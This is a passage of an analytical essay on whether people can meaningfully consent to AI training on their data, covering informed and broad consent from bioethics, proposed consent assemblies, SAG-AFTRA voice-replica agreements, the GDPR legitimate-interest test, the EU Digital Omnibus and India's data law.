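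In a later article, *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Millum and Bromwich turn this into a rule that people who ask for consent must disclose information they know, have reason to think is relevant, and judge the other person would reasonably expect to hear.

The article also describes how little participants in medical research understand. In a study of American cancer patients in trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had already been proven the best for their cancer, and 64% failed to recognise that the trial carried extra risks. An expert panel on biobanks, which store samples for research, agreed on a list of facts that participants must understand. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still hadn't grasped them all after reviewing them and retaking a test. Many panel members were reluctant to turn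 those people away. Millum and Bromwich think their distinction explains this reluctance. It could also have a less principled explanation, since excluding a third of volunteers would make a biobank worse.

Their comparison of the two researchers is a good reply to the complaint that consent to AI can't be informed because developers can't predict what their models will do. Unpredicted outputs are like the undiscovered risk, and a company that admits it doesn't know everything its customers will do with a voice isn't hiding anything.

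But the reply works less well when several companies are involved. The voice company may know nothing about political advertising while the developer, two steps down the chain, is already negotiating with a campaign. Millum and Bromwich's rule concerns what the party asking for consent knows. They add that a researcher who is negligently ignorant of a risk is at fault, but doesn't exercise the kind of control that invalidates consent. A voice company could therefore keep its narrators' consent valid by deliberately not finding out what companies further down the chain plan to do. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover what every company relying on the consent knows, not only the company that obtained it.

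### Which descriptions matter

As O'Neill points out, someone who agrees to an act under one description hasn't agreed to it under every other description that is true of it. The narrator has agreed to "generating speech in her voice" but not to "telling voters that she supports a candidate", even though both may describe the same thirty seconds of sound.

Manson accepts this about agreement but not about permission. The patient didn't agree to a Scottish syringe, but she did permit the clinician to use one. That leaves the question of which descriptions of an act matter. Millum and Bromwich's answer is those that would make the act a violation of someone's rights if she hadn't permitted it. So it matters that the clinician is putting a needle in her vein and removing blood, but not where the syringe was made. By this test, the political description matters if people have a claim against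 others attributing to them opinions they haven't expressed, and it is hard to believe they don't.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill describe consent as a waiver of particular expectations. A patient who consents to an operation waives the expectation that nobody will cut her during it, but she still expects the surgeon not to lie to her. The narrator waived her expectation that nobody would copy her voice when she signed the contract, but the advertisement violates a different expectation, that nobody will attribute opinions to her.

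The account depends on people having settled expectations to waive, and with synthetic voices they often don't. People generally know that a surgeon shouldn't sell photographs of an operation, but few have a firm view about whether a model trained on a thousand voices may sound slightly like one of those voices.

Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes a condition on what the consent covers from a condition on whether the person consents at all. If the narrator permits "books only", making the advertisement wrongs her, but the audiobooks are still permitted. If she consents only on condition that nobody uses her voice in politics, the company that makes the advertisement may have had no permission for the audiobooks either. The second kind of condition gives the companies a much stronger reason to watch their customers.

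### Broad, blanket and dynamic consent

Medical researchers have been asking for open-ended permission for years. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health information, often for studies nobody has thought of when the donor gives the sample. Some have asked for blanket consent, one agreement to any future use, which *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* (Thompson and McNamee, 2017) compares to a "carte blanche". Many now use broad consent, which adds stated limits and oversight. According to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025), an ethics committee usually checks whether each new use falls within what the participants agreed to. UK Biobank's form, for example, permits storage and use for "health-related research purposes". Manson notes that this sort of agreement doesn't allow a biobank to sell the data or give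 it to the police or insurance companies.

Dynamic consent runs on an online platform, where donors can also revise their earlier choices. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) also describes tiered consent, in which donors choose categories such as cancer research, and meta-consent, in which they choose how and when researchers should ask them. For the narrator, blanket consent would allow anyone to do anything with her voice. Broad consent might allow any reading product that a committee approved, and under dynamic consent she would get a message on her phone about each new one.

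Barnes and colleagues warn that the more often people are asked to choose, the less attention they give each request. They propose combining broad initial consent with a permanent record of how researchers have used each sample and plan to use it. Curious donors could ask a chatbot to explain the record, and others could ignore it.

Hansson (2008), in *Ethics and biobanks*, defends broad consent against the charge that it is uninformed. The legal scholar Timothy Caulfield and the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason had argued that informed consent requires specific information. Árnason thought this had to include the aims and methods of a particular study: "The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes." Hansson, quoting an earlier paper by his research group, replies that this argument assumes an answer to the question of what information is appropriate. If many studies have much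 the same risks and benefits, a general description may tell donors everything relevant to their choice. Hansson also appeals to Kant's idea of autonomy, in which people consider others' interests as well as their own, so a donor can be thinking of future patients when she lets somebody else choose the studies.

The reply succeeds when the uses differ only in detail. Another analysis of a stored blood sample probably exposes the donor to about the same risk as the last, and a narrator has little reason to care whether a model reads a thriller or a romance. But people also care about what a study is for. A donor may be happy to help with diabetes research and appalled to help with biological weapons, even if the risk to her is the same. Similarly, a narrator may accept a model reading novels but object to it reading political advertisements.

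Some defenders therefore read broad consent as consent to a system of governance. The donor agrees that certain people, following certain rules, will decide which studies go ahead. She can find out now who those people are and what they refuse, but not what scientists will want to study in ten years. This answers Árnason better, because the donor is properly informed about what she agrees to. It also makes her consent depend on the system continuing to work as described. Hansson's defence already relies on this to some extent, since it assumes that ordinary ethics boards examine both the biobank and every project that uses it. Hansson sees extra supervisory councils as a layer of bureaucracy that takes money from research.

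### What the public and patients think of it

In *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) surveyed a nationally representative American sample in June 2014. They approached 2,654 people, and 1,599 took part. The researchers described an imaginary biobank and asked for opinions on five policies. They used the term "blanket consent", but told people that a committee would review every study, so they were describing broad consent in the sense used here.

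| Policy | Found it unacceptable | Called it the worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | 44% | 38% |
| Broad consent with a warning about morally controversial research | 28% | 4% |
| Broad consent with information on current studies and a chance to withdraw | 29% | 6% |
| Broad consent with a list of research types that donors can exclude | 35% | 7% |
| Separate consent for each study | 43% | 45% |

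People disliked both extremes. Roughly two thirds initially said they would give broad consent, but this fell to about half when the researchers mentioned that the samples might help to develop safer and more effective abortion methods. Of seven such controversial uses, respondents who called broad consent the worst policy were unwilling to donate for 3.6 on average, compared with 2.1 for those who most disliked separate consent. De Vries and colleagues conclude that biobanks should at least warn donors about such research, since it affects their decisions.

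People's objections varied with the purpose of the research, which is a problem for Hansson's argument about similar risks. The results are equally a problem for the assumption that people want to approve every use. But the short descriptions may have influenced the answers, since the one for separate consent included a warning that it would be expensive and might make many studies impossible. The survey also measured how popular the policies were, not whether consent under them is valid. If 44% find broad consent unacceptable, they can refuse it without invalidating anyone else's agreement.

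van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, let people explain themselves at greater length. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they held telephone interviews, lasting nearly an hour on average, with 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organisations. Twelve of the 22 spoke favourably of broad consent. Several saw sharing their data as a way of giving something back, and some stressed how badly research on rare diseases needs it.

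As they went on, though, most wanted to know what the research was for, which broad consent leaves open. One was reluctant to release data "for all eternity with an unknown destination". Another feared that in five years AI might be able to decode data that seemed safe today. Their suggestions included renewing consent every few years and letting patients choose how much control to keep. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose a "dynamic broad consent", in which an app tells donors about finished and planned studies and lets them withdraw from any study.

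This small number of interviews can't show how common these views are. All 13 members came from two organisations that run their own patient registries, so they were probably more comfortable than most people with sharing data, which makes their doubts more telling. The interviews also suggest a problem with surveys that find strong support for broad consent, because many of these people first approved of data sharing in general but turned out to want a different form of consent.

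### What AI companies would have to supply

The main objection to using broad consent for AI is that most AI supply chains have nobody to decide who may use the data, as a biobank does for its samples. Without that oversight, what the companies call broad consent is blanket consent. The narrator's dataset firm, for example, licenses her recordings to developers who pay. No committee checks whether a political advertisement fits what she agreed to, and no access rule stops the app company from selling one.

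Medicine's own safeguards have gaps. Rothstein and colleagues point out that American researchers may remove identifying details from samples and health records and then use them without consent or outside oversight. Good rules don't guarantee public trust either. Thompson and McNamee cite care.data, a British plan to pool patients' medical records, which failed largely because the public didn't accept it.

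Biobanks also have advantages that an AI company wouldn't gain by setting up a committee. They can usually separate a sample from the donor's name, whereas a cloned voice may be recognisable to anyone who knows the speaker. They can appeal to the public good. Thompson and McNamee think the case for broad consent is weaker in a project that collects genetic data from healthy athletes, because it offers little benefit to them or their community. A narrator whose recordings help a company to replace narrators has even less reason to give broad consent. In the American survey, more than four in ten people wouldn't give it if companies might patent and profit from the results. Public support for medical biobanks is therefore poor evidence that people would accept the same terms from a speech company.

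These differences defeat the claim that contracts like the narrator's already amount to broad consent. AI companies might still be able to obtain it, because they can set up committees and write access rules. The narrator would need a list of permitted and forbidden uses, and a body that checks each new kind of use against that list and can turn customers away. That body shouldn't earn more by approving more uses. She would also need a way to see what it had approved.

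Such a body is harder to place here than at a biobank, which can refuse to give the next researcher a sample. The dataset firm can refuse the next developer, but once a developer has trained a model, the firm has no direct control over the model's customers. The review would have to take place at the company that runs the model, which can cut a customer off. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can review what people do with it, and a narrator could give only blanket consent. That consent might still be valid by Millum and Bromwich's standard, provided she understood that strangers could make her voice say anything. A developer would have to tell her so in those words, and would probably find fewer narrators willing to sign.

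## The view that groups should decide

Broad consent still leaves each person to decide alone about her own data. Supporters of collective consent, in which a group makes the decision or somebody makes it for the group, think individual decisions can't work for AI. Data about one person often reveals things about others who had no say, and one person's refusal makes almost no difference to a model trained on the data of millions.

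### One person's data and other people

Suppose five friends share a message thread and one of them lets an AI company train on it. The company also gets messages from the other four, whom it never asked. It could ask them and delete the messages of anyone who refuses, but the replies would still reveal some of what that person wrote.

Genetic data is harder to separate. A woman sends a saliva sample to a testing company, agrees to research, and turns out to carry a gene variant that raises the risk of cancer. Each of her children has a 50% chance of carrying it, and her brother's chance is about the same. The company has learned something about all of them but has dealt only with her. It can't delete her relatives' part of the data and keep hers, because they share the DNA. Refusing would not have fully protected her either, since her brother's sample could have revealed much the same about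 her.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a family could decide together, or a whole community for a large genetic project. This works less well when relatives disagree. If everyone has to agree, a brother can stop his sister from having her own DNA tested, and if the majority decides, three siblings can hand over information about a fourth. The sister's relatives have a stake in her decision, but it doesn't follow that they have a right to make it. A memoir also exposes the writer's family, but few people would say she needs each relative's permission to publish it.

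Kyi and colleagues cite the researcher Zong, who argues that one person's refusal doesn't change companies' general practices. That is true, as the earlier example of the borrower and the lending model showed, but consent was never a way to reform an industry. A narrator who refuses keeps her own voice out of the reading app, even if the developer builds a nearly identical model from other people's voices. To stop that model from taking work from her, she needs other narrators to refuse too. This is a good reason for narrators to bargain together, but developers should still ask each of them for consent.

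### How a consent assembly would work

Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly" based on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and advise the government. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to consider abortion and same-sex marriage. A consent assembly would begin with a written request from a regulator or a company, setting out the proposed use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A data protection authority might run the assembly, perhaps with help from non-profits.

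Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the members match the population in age, gender and other respects. Kyi and colleagues would also balance members' attitudes to privacy, and hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns. The members would hear from the companies that want the data, and from regulators, lawyers and campaigners, then discuss the request with a neutral facilitator. They would consider one purpose at a time, because an assembly for every company would be impractical, and could set different rules for, say, health services and social media.

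The assembly could accept the request, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as a limit on which companies may collect the data or how long they may keep it. It would issue a recommendation only if at least 75% of members agreed. Ordinary citizens' assemblies often reach that level of agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three quarters of proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. After a rejection, the company could revise its proposal and go to another assembly. Since Kyi and colleagues recommend choosing new members when an assembly reconvenes, a company that kept reapplying might eventually get members who were more willing to approve its request.

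The design is weakest in how it would bind developers to the decision. Regulators and companies would "ideally" follow the recommendation, and would have to explain themselves when they didn't. Kyi and colleagues suggest recording decisions in codes of conduct under the GDPR, with a body to enforce them, or eventually adding assembly decisions to the regulation's legal grounds for using data. But companies join such codes voluntarily, so a developer that disliked a decision could stay out, and adding a legal ground would require legislation.

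In their example about generative AI, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for images their users have uploaded. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before they could have known that such technology would exist. The platforms can't trace everyone concerned, because some users have deleted their accounts and many photographs show people who never had one. The platforms are worried about the legal risk and ask for an assembly. The data protection authority picks both people who have uploaded photographs to these platforms and people who haven't, and runs a separate assembly for women and racialised people. Members ask how the start-up would process the images, what the model could produce and what would prevent misuse.

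They refuse. Many say that the original consent doesn't cover this use, and they have ethical concerns about reusing old data. The start-up may try again with images that people uploaded after they knew about generative AI.

Nobody has tried the design. Kyi and colleagues describe their work as speculative, and although an outside expert checked that the example was realistic, they wrote its ending themselves, so the refusal does not show what a real assembly would decide. Research on citizens' assemblies has found good discussion and some resistance to manipulation, which is better evidence that the public can handle a complicated subject. But those assemblies advised on policy and did not give a company permission to use other people's photographs.

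### What a union has negotiated for voices

Performers already bargain collectively over AI. In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other media performers, announced an agreement with Replica Studios, which makes synthetic voices. The agreement set minimum terms, required performers' consent and, SAG-AFTRA said, let them opt out of the continued use of their voices in new works.

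A second agreement, in August 2024, covered Narrativ, a platform that makes audio advertisements with digital replicas of performers' voices. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an advertiser must tell performers what the product is and show them a draft of the advertisement, and performers can decline. Performers set their own price above a union minimum. Narrativ may not use the recordings to train a foundational model, and must delete them and the replica if the performer leaves. These terms were due to expire in March 2025, according to the Joint Policy Committee's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract*.

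Newer contracts cover much more of the industry. Video game performers ratified one in July 2025 after a strike of nearly a year, and film and television actors ratified theirs in June 2026. In October 2026, members approved new television animation contracts, which promise stronger protections against AI, with 94.5% of the vote (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026). The table draws on the Narrativ terms, Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

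| Use | What the union's terms require |
|---|---|
| An audio advertisement made through Narrativ | The performer's agreement to that advertisement |
| New dialogue in a game from a recognisable voice replica | The performer's separate written consent, with a few exceptions |
| Dubbing a film into another language with a replica | The performer's consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
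| Noise reduction and changes of pitch or timing in a game | No consent |
| Digital changes to a film within the script the performer received | No additional consent |
| A producer's sale of a licence to train a public AI system on film performances | Notice to the union, and a meeting if it asks for one |

For most uses that imitate a particular performer, then, the union negotiates the minimum terms and the performer still decides. This protects her more than a consent form could. Game companies mostly can't ask for permission covering future games when they first hire someone. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, this protects performers from pressure to sign away broad rights before they start the job. But a producer can refuse to hire a performer who won't agree to a replica, SAG-AFTRA said in its answers to members about the 2023 film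 contract.

Performers can also refuse consent as a group. TRT World reported that the 2025 game contract lets them suspend consent to new generated material during a strike. Without such a rule, a company could respond to a strike by generating the strikers' voices. But performers can't revoke consent because of a strike if their replica is already built into a game to produce speech as people play, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*.

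The union has gained the least on the training of general-purpose models. A studio that licenses films for training has to tell the union and discuss the licence if asked, but performers cannot veto it. The game contract also applies only to a replica that is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, so it would do little for a narrator whose voice is one of many used to train a model.

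### Whether a group's decision is consent

People can consent through someone else. A performer may let her agent accept or refuse offers on Narrativ, and the agent's yes counts as hers because she chose the agent and can dismiss them. A group could consent for its members in the same way if each of them had authorised it.

Union votes fall some way short of that. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90% of the votes cast favoured the 2026 film contract, but only about 19% of eligible members voted. So about 17% of eligible members approved terms that apply to everyone who works under the contract. The union said that its voiceover members had approved the Replica agreement, but Lewis Silkin's *Whose voice is it anyway* (2024) describes many performers saying online that nobody had consulted them, and PC Gamer's *Actors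 union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* reported the same complaint from veteran voice actors. The agreement required each performer's consent, so it didn't allow the objectors' voices to be replicated without their permission. They may have feared losing work to replicas of other performers, which their own right to refuse couldn't prevent.

Nobody votes for the members of a consent assembly. Kyi and colleagues compare it to a democracy or a union, but voters can remove a representative, and union members can reject a contract. An assembly's claim to speak for the public depends on its members resembling the public. If a hundred people much like the narrator agreed to let an app copy her voice, that would be a good reason to expect her to agree, but she still wouldn't have given her own consent.

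Kyi and colleagues would allow dissenters to opt out individually. This could work for someone with an account on one of the platforms, but not for a stranger in the background of someone else's photograph, since the platforms asked for an assembly because they couldn't trace such people. EU law requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, so a company can't treat everyone who fails to opt out as having consented. Kyi and colleagues accept that an assembly may also struggle to be as specific as the GDPR requires, and suggest that it could instead recommend default settings for people to accept or change.

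An assembly also probably could not bind companies further down the chain. Under the 2026 film contract, a producer who sells a performer's replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. The union can enforce this because it has a contract with the producer, whereas an assembly has no contract with anyone. If an assembly allowed the start-up to train on the photographs but banned political images, and the start-up's customer made some anyway, the members would have no claim against the customer. A regulator might be able to act against the customer if the law gave it the power and the customer was in its jurisdiction.

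Defenders of assemblies can accept all of this and reply that an assembly has legitimate authority rather than consent. A council may have the right to permit a factory without every neighbour's consent to the noise. Manson's official who grants building consent has the same sort of power. A donor who accepts a biobank's system of governance has at least agreed to let its committee choose, but the people in the photographs have agreed to nothing. The assembly's right to decide for them must therefore come from a law that sets it up, a fair selection of members, a proper hearing for objections and limits on what it may decide.

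This is the better account of assemblies. It suits linked data, because somebody has to decide when no one person can speak for everyone affected, but it is a poor fit for a recognisable voice. An assembly might properly decide whether companies may train on photographs of crowds, but it would need an extraordinary reason to give away the narrator's voice against her will.

Critics who think that consent to AI is incoherent could welcome this reply, since it replaces consent with authority. An assembly can improve people's understanding and bargaining position, and it can act where nobody can find everyone affected. But it needs something definite to decide about, just as a person does. If nobody can say what a model is for, a hundred people who study it for twenty days can't say either. If they can settle on a purpose, a list of companies and a time limit, a company could put those same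 terms to one person.

The Narrativ agreement is better evidence against the incoherence claim. Under it, a performer approves one advertisement for one named product, on a platform she can leave. On paper, this meets the conditions that critics say AI can't meet. It does so partly because the agreement forbids Narrativ to train a foundational model on her voice, so it isn't an example of meaningful consent to that kind of training.

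## The view that AI training should rest on other legal grounds

Many AI companies and some legal scholars conclude that the law should let developers train general-purpose models on people's comments, reviews and holiday photographs without consent, limit what developers do with the data, and give people a way to object. A union can bargain for performers because it knows who they are and can call a strike, but most of the people whose data ends up in these models have never dealt with the developer, and no assembly has met to decide for them.

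The main practical argument against relying on consent is the size of training datasets. SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, a guide by a web analytics company, points out that they contain billions of items and that a developer can't get consent from everyone whose data it took from the web. Another argument is that consent protects users poorly. If clicking "agree" excuses whatever a company does next, the company will put its effort into getting the click. A law that forbids a harmful use protects people whether or not they clicked.

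### Four responses to weak consent

According to Levinson and Pozen, US law has come to rely more on consent over the past fifty years, while people have gained more reasons to doubt it. These reasons include power imbalances, poor information and psychologists' evidence that people often choose badly. Levinson and Pozen call the result a crisis, meaning a loss of public confidence in what consent can do. They know of no polls that track this confidence, so they infer the loss from signs of discontent in many areas of law, and its size is hard to judge.

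They group the possible responses into four kinds: lowering the standard for what counts as consent, abandoning consent, strengthening the rules that protect it, and addressing the background conditions. Each has a counterpart in AI training.

A platform weakens the meaning of consent if it announces a new policy on AI and treats everyone who keeps using the service as having agreed. This takes almost no effort, but the platform then claims permission that people never gave. If lawmakers abandon consent, developers can train without asking, and lawmakers decide what developers may do. Lawmakers could instead strengthen the rules on consent, for instance by requiring a separate signature for AI training.

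Changing the background conditions might mean giving narrators more bargaining power, or letting people who dislike one platform's terms move to another. Levinson and Pozen warn that such reforms can improve one kind of consent while weakening another. For example, a union contract gives performers more power against studios but binds performers who voted against it.

Levinson and Pozen think that reforming the consent rules alone will usually fail to protect vulnerable people, because the causes lie outside those rules. But they call consent "indispensable" to a legal order that values autonomy. Their argument therefore supports moving some decisions away from individuals, but not a general rule that companies don't need to ask for consent.

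In *Murky Consent* (2024), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove takes a position between the first two responses. He argues that consent to the use of personal data is nearly always a fiction, and that lawmakers should stop trying to make it real and treat most of it as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none. Murky consent would give a company only weak and limited permission. The company would still have duties to ask appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks.

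Under such a rule, the narrator's signature on the vague contract would let the voice company do ordinary things with her recordings. It wouldn't cover the political advertisement, however broadly a lawyer had worded "speech technology purposes". Nobody would have to work out what she silently intended, but judges would have to decide what people reasonably expect of synthetic voices, which is still unsettled. Consent would also add little, because the company would have to be loyal and careful whatever the user clicked.

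### The legitimate-interest test

Under the GDPR, the main alternative to consent for AI training is the ground of legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board explained how this ground applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

The company first names its interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The Board's examples include building a chatbot to help users and a system to detect fraud. Next, the company must show that it needs the personal data, meaning that it could not reach the same goal with less of it or none.

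Finally, the company weighs its interest against the effects on the people concerned. Their reasonable expectations matter a good deal, and these depend on whether they made the data public, whether they know it is online, what dealings they have with the company, and how others might later use the model. A privacy notice alone doesn't mean they could reasonably expect the training. A company can strengthen its case by removing identifying details, avoiding websites that prohibit scraping, or letting people opt out without giving a reason before training begins.

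The Board also considers whether other companies may later use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must still specify its purpose, as it would if it relied on consent.

Suppose the developer in the narrator's chain had ignored the contracts and copied her recordings from a website. It would probably fail the necessity test, because it could have paid willing narrators instead. A developer that copies speech from ten million people can argue more plausibly that it had no such alternative. Taking data from more people therefore makes the test easier to pass, which looks perverse. A defender of the test can answer that each of the ten million contributes and suffers very little. That is often true when a model learns how people speak in general, but not when its users can make it imitate one of them.

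People also lose some control when a company moves from consent to legitimate interests, because the right to object is weaker than the right to withdraw consent.

| | Consent | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The company may not use the data | The company may use the data |
| How the person stops the use | By withdrawing, without giving a reason | By objecting, on grounds relating to their own situation |
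| Whether the company can refuse | No | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests |

The top row probably makes the most difference in practice, since most people do nothing. To object, a person must also know who has their data. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that got personal data from somewhere else to tell the people concerned, but excuses it when this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer with a dataset from across the web will usually claim this exception. Few of the people in the dataset then know they could object, even though the developer's right to train rests partly on their right to do so.

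### The Cologne court and Meta's public posts

A German court had the chance to apply the test in 2025, after Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU unless they objected. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, and the court refused on 23 May.

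The judges accepted that developing AI is a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. They thought this interest outweighed the interests of the people affected because Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and would remove details such as names and email addresses. Meta had also told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private. The court knew that the posts would include sensitive information, some of it about people other than the author, but didn't think this made the training unlawful. It also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, because Meta would not link an individual user's data across its services.

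The court examined the case only summarily, in urgent proceedings, so its decision is limited evidence of how the EU's highest court would decide. Its reasoning about expectations is also open to doubt. Someone who posted a photograph in 2012 had no reason to expect that a language model would learn from it, and a chance to object in 2025 makes up for this only if she saw the message telling her about it.

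The case is a poor guide to longer chains of organisations, because Meta itself collected the posts, trained the model and put it into its own products. Every author had an account with Meta, so it could write to all of them and give them a setting to change. Another developer that copied the same posts would have had no way to notify the authors. The notice and the easy objection, which both helped Meta, would then be missing or much weaker.

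### The EU's Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers could settle the matter by naming AI in the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would have applied where using personal data was "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing and operating AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article recognised such use as a potential legitimate interest, subject to tests of necessity and balance. Companies would have had to use no more data than they needed, be open about its use, and give people an unconditional right to object.

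Accounts differ on what the EU's two data protection bodies thought of the idea in their February 2026 opinion. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, a news report from April, says they were in favour, provided there were safeguards. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* say the bodies saw no need to add the ground. Both may be right, since the bodies could have thought the article unnecessary but tolerable.

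The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were more hostile at first, and their compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's headline greatly overstated the effect, because companies were already relying on the GDPR's general rule on legitimate interests. After an earlier report that the article might be dropped, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* observed that dropping it could be seen as preserving the existing position.

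The deletion didn't last either. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a text of 21 May added wording that AI development may rely on legitimate interests. But the wording was in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that recitals can influence how judges read a law but don't bind anyone. The package then stalled in June. According to the same blog's *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* (2026), Denmark, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden reportedly objected, perhaps because they thought it simplified too little. Ireland took over the chair in July and reopened the question of AI.

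Several governments still disliked a special rule. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued it would break with the GDPR's principle of regulating conduct rather than particular technologies. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data, and to anonymise it. Ambassadors failed to reach a deal on 7 October, but on 21 October they agreed on a 179-page text, which Rijo (2026) described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

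That text puts the rule back into the body of the law as Article 88bis. As KIberblick summarises it, companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, subject to the balancing test that this ground requires. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR apply to all such processing. Sensitive data, such as health information, may be in a training set only incidentally. A company that finds some must delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council itself refers more vaguely to "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

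Sources disagree about whether Germany backed the Council's position. The privacy group noyb wrote two days later in *AI* (2026) that Germany had supported it. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. KIberblick lists the same three countries but cites Rudl, so it doesn't independently confirm the vote.

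The two accounts are compatible if noyb meant the article on AI and Rudl meant the whole package. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) said the German government applauded the AI rule and asked for more, including weaker rights to demand information and corrections from AI companies. The German complaints that Rudl and KIberblick report are about cookies, a missing impact assessment and trade secrets. Germany most likely liked Article 88bis but voted against the text that contained it.

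### What noyb objects to and what supporters reply

noyb calls the Council's article a "digital expropriation". It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and messages they typed decades ago. noyb also argues that the article would presume that companies have an overriding interest, and that the safeguards are empty because Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR would apply even if nobody mentioned them. It expects large American firms to gain most, since few European companies have as much data or money.

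Supporters answer that companies need to know what the law allows. Thirteen groups, mostly business associations from central and eastern Europe, complained in a September letter, *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), that a recital would let each country interpret the law differently. They wrote that small firms face long, costly and uncertain assessments, which discourage them from building AI in Europe. Irish ministers similarly defended the October text as a way to cut costs while keeping high privacy standards.

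noyb's claim that AI processing would become lawful automatically goes too far if the balancing test remains, as KIberblick reports. Its worry about a presumption is more convincing. The digital rights network EDRi shares it, and warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that a special rule could make large-scale reuse of data look acceptable from the start. Naming AI in the law settles the first part of the test in the company's favour, and a judge might take this as a hint about the balance too.

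Both sides' slogans understate the importance of the right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right. According to noyb and KIberblick, the Council refers instead to Article 21, under which people give reasons and the company can sometimes refuse. If the aim is to give companies certainty, an unconditional right would do so at least as well, because nobody would have to argue about whose grounds were compelling.

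Supporters have a stronger argument about small firms, because a lengthy legal assessment costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Google. But the same rule would let Google use the data it already holds. Neither the letter nor noyb gives figures showing whether European firms would catch up or fall further behind.

The new article on pseudonymisation in the Council's text could affect the narrator more. KIberblick reports that, under this article, data without names would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. The developer in her chain receives recordings with only a speaker number. If it couldn't identify her, it would need no legal ground for the training, and she would have nothing to object to. This argument is weaker for a voice than for a list of purchases, because people who know her can recognise her voice.

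According to Ströbele Romero, negotiations can't begin until Parliament settles its position, due in February 2027, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They must work through more than 1,500 amendments. On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission's proposal, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

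### India's choice of consent

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies mainly on consent instead. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. People must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The Act lists "legitimate uses" that need no consent, such as medical emergencies, state benefits and certain employment purposes. But it has no general ground like legitimate interests, so a bank that wants to train a general model on customers' messages must get their consent or anonymise the messages.

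The contrast is smaller for data from the web. The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and gives the example of someone who blogs about her views on social media. A developer can train on her posts without asking her, and without giving her the right to object that she would have in Europe. The exemption doesn't cover a photograph of her that a friend posted, because she didn't make it public herself. A developer that copies millions of pages can hardly tell which data people posted about themselves and which data others posted about them.

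India's law is thus weak evidence that an AI industry can rely on consent. It requires consent where a company already knows the people and could ask them, but not for much of the data for which permission is hardest to get. There is also little experience with the law so far, because the government published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of them.

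### Whether this view concedes that consent is incoherent

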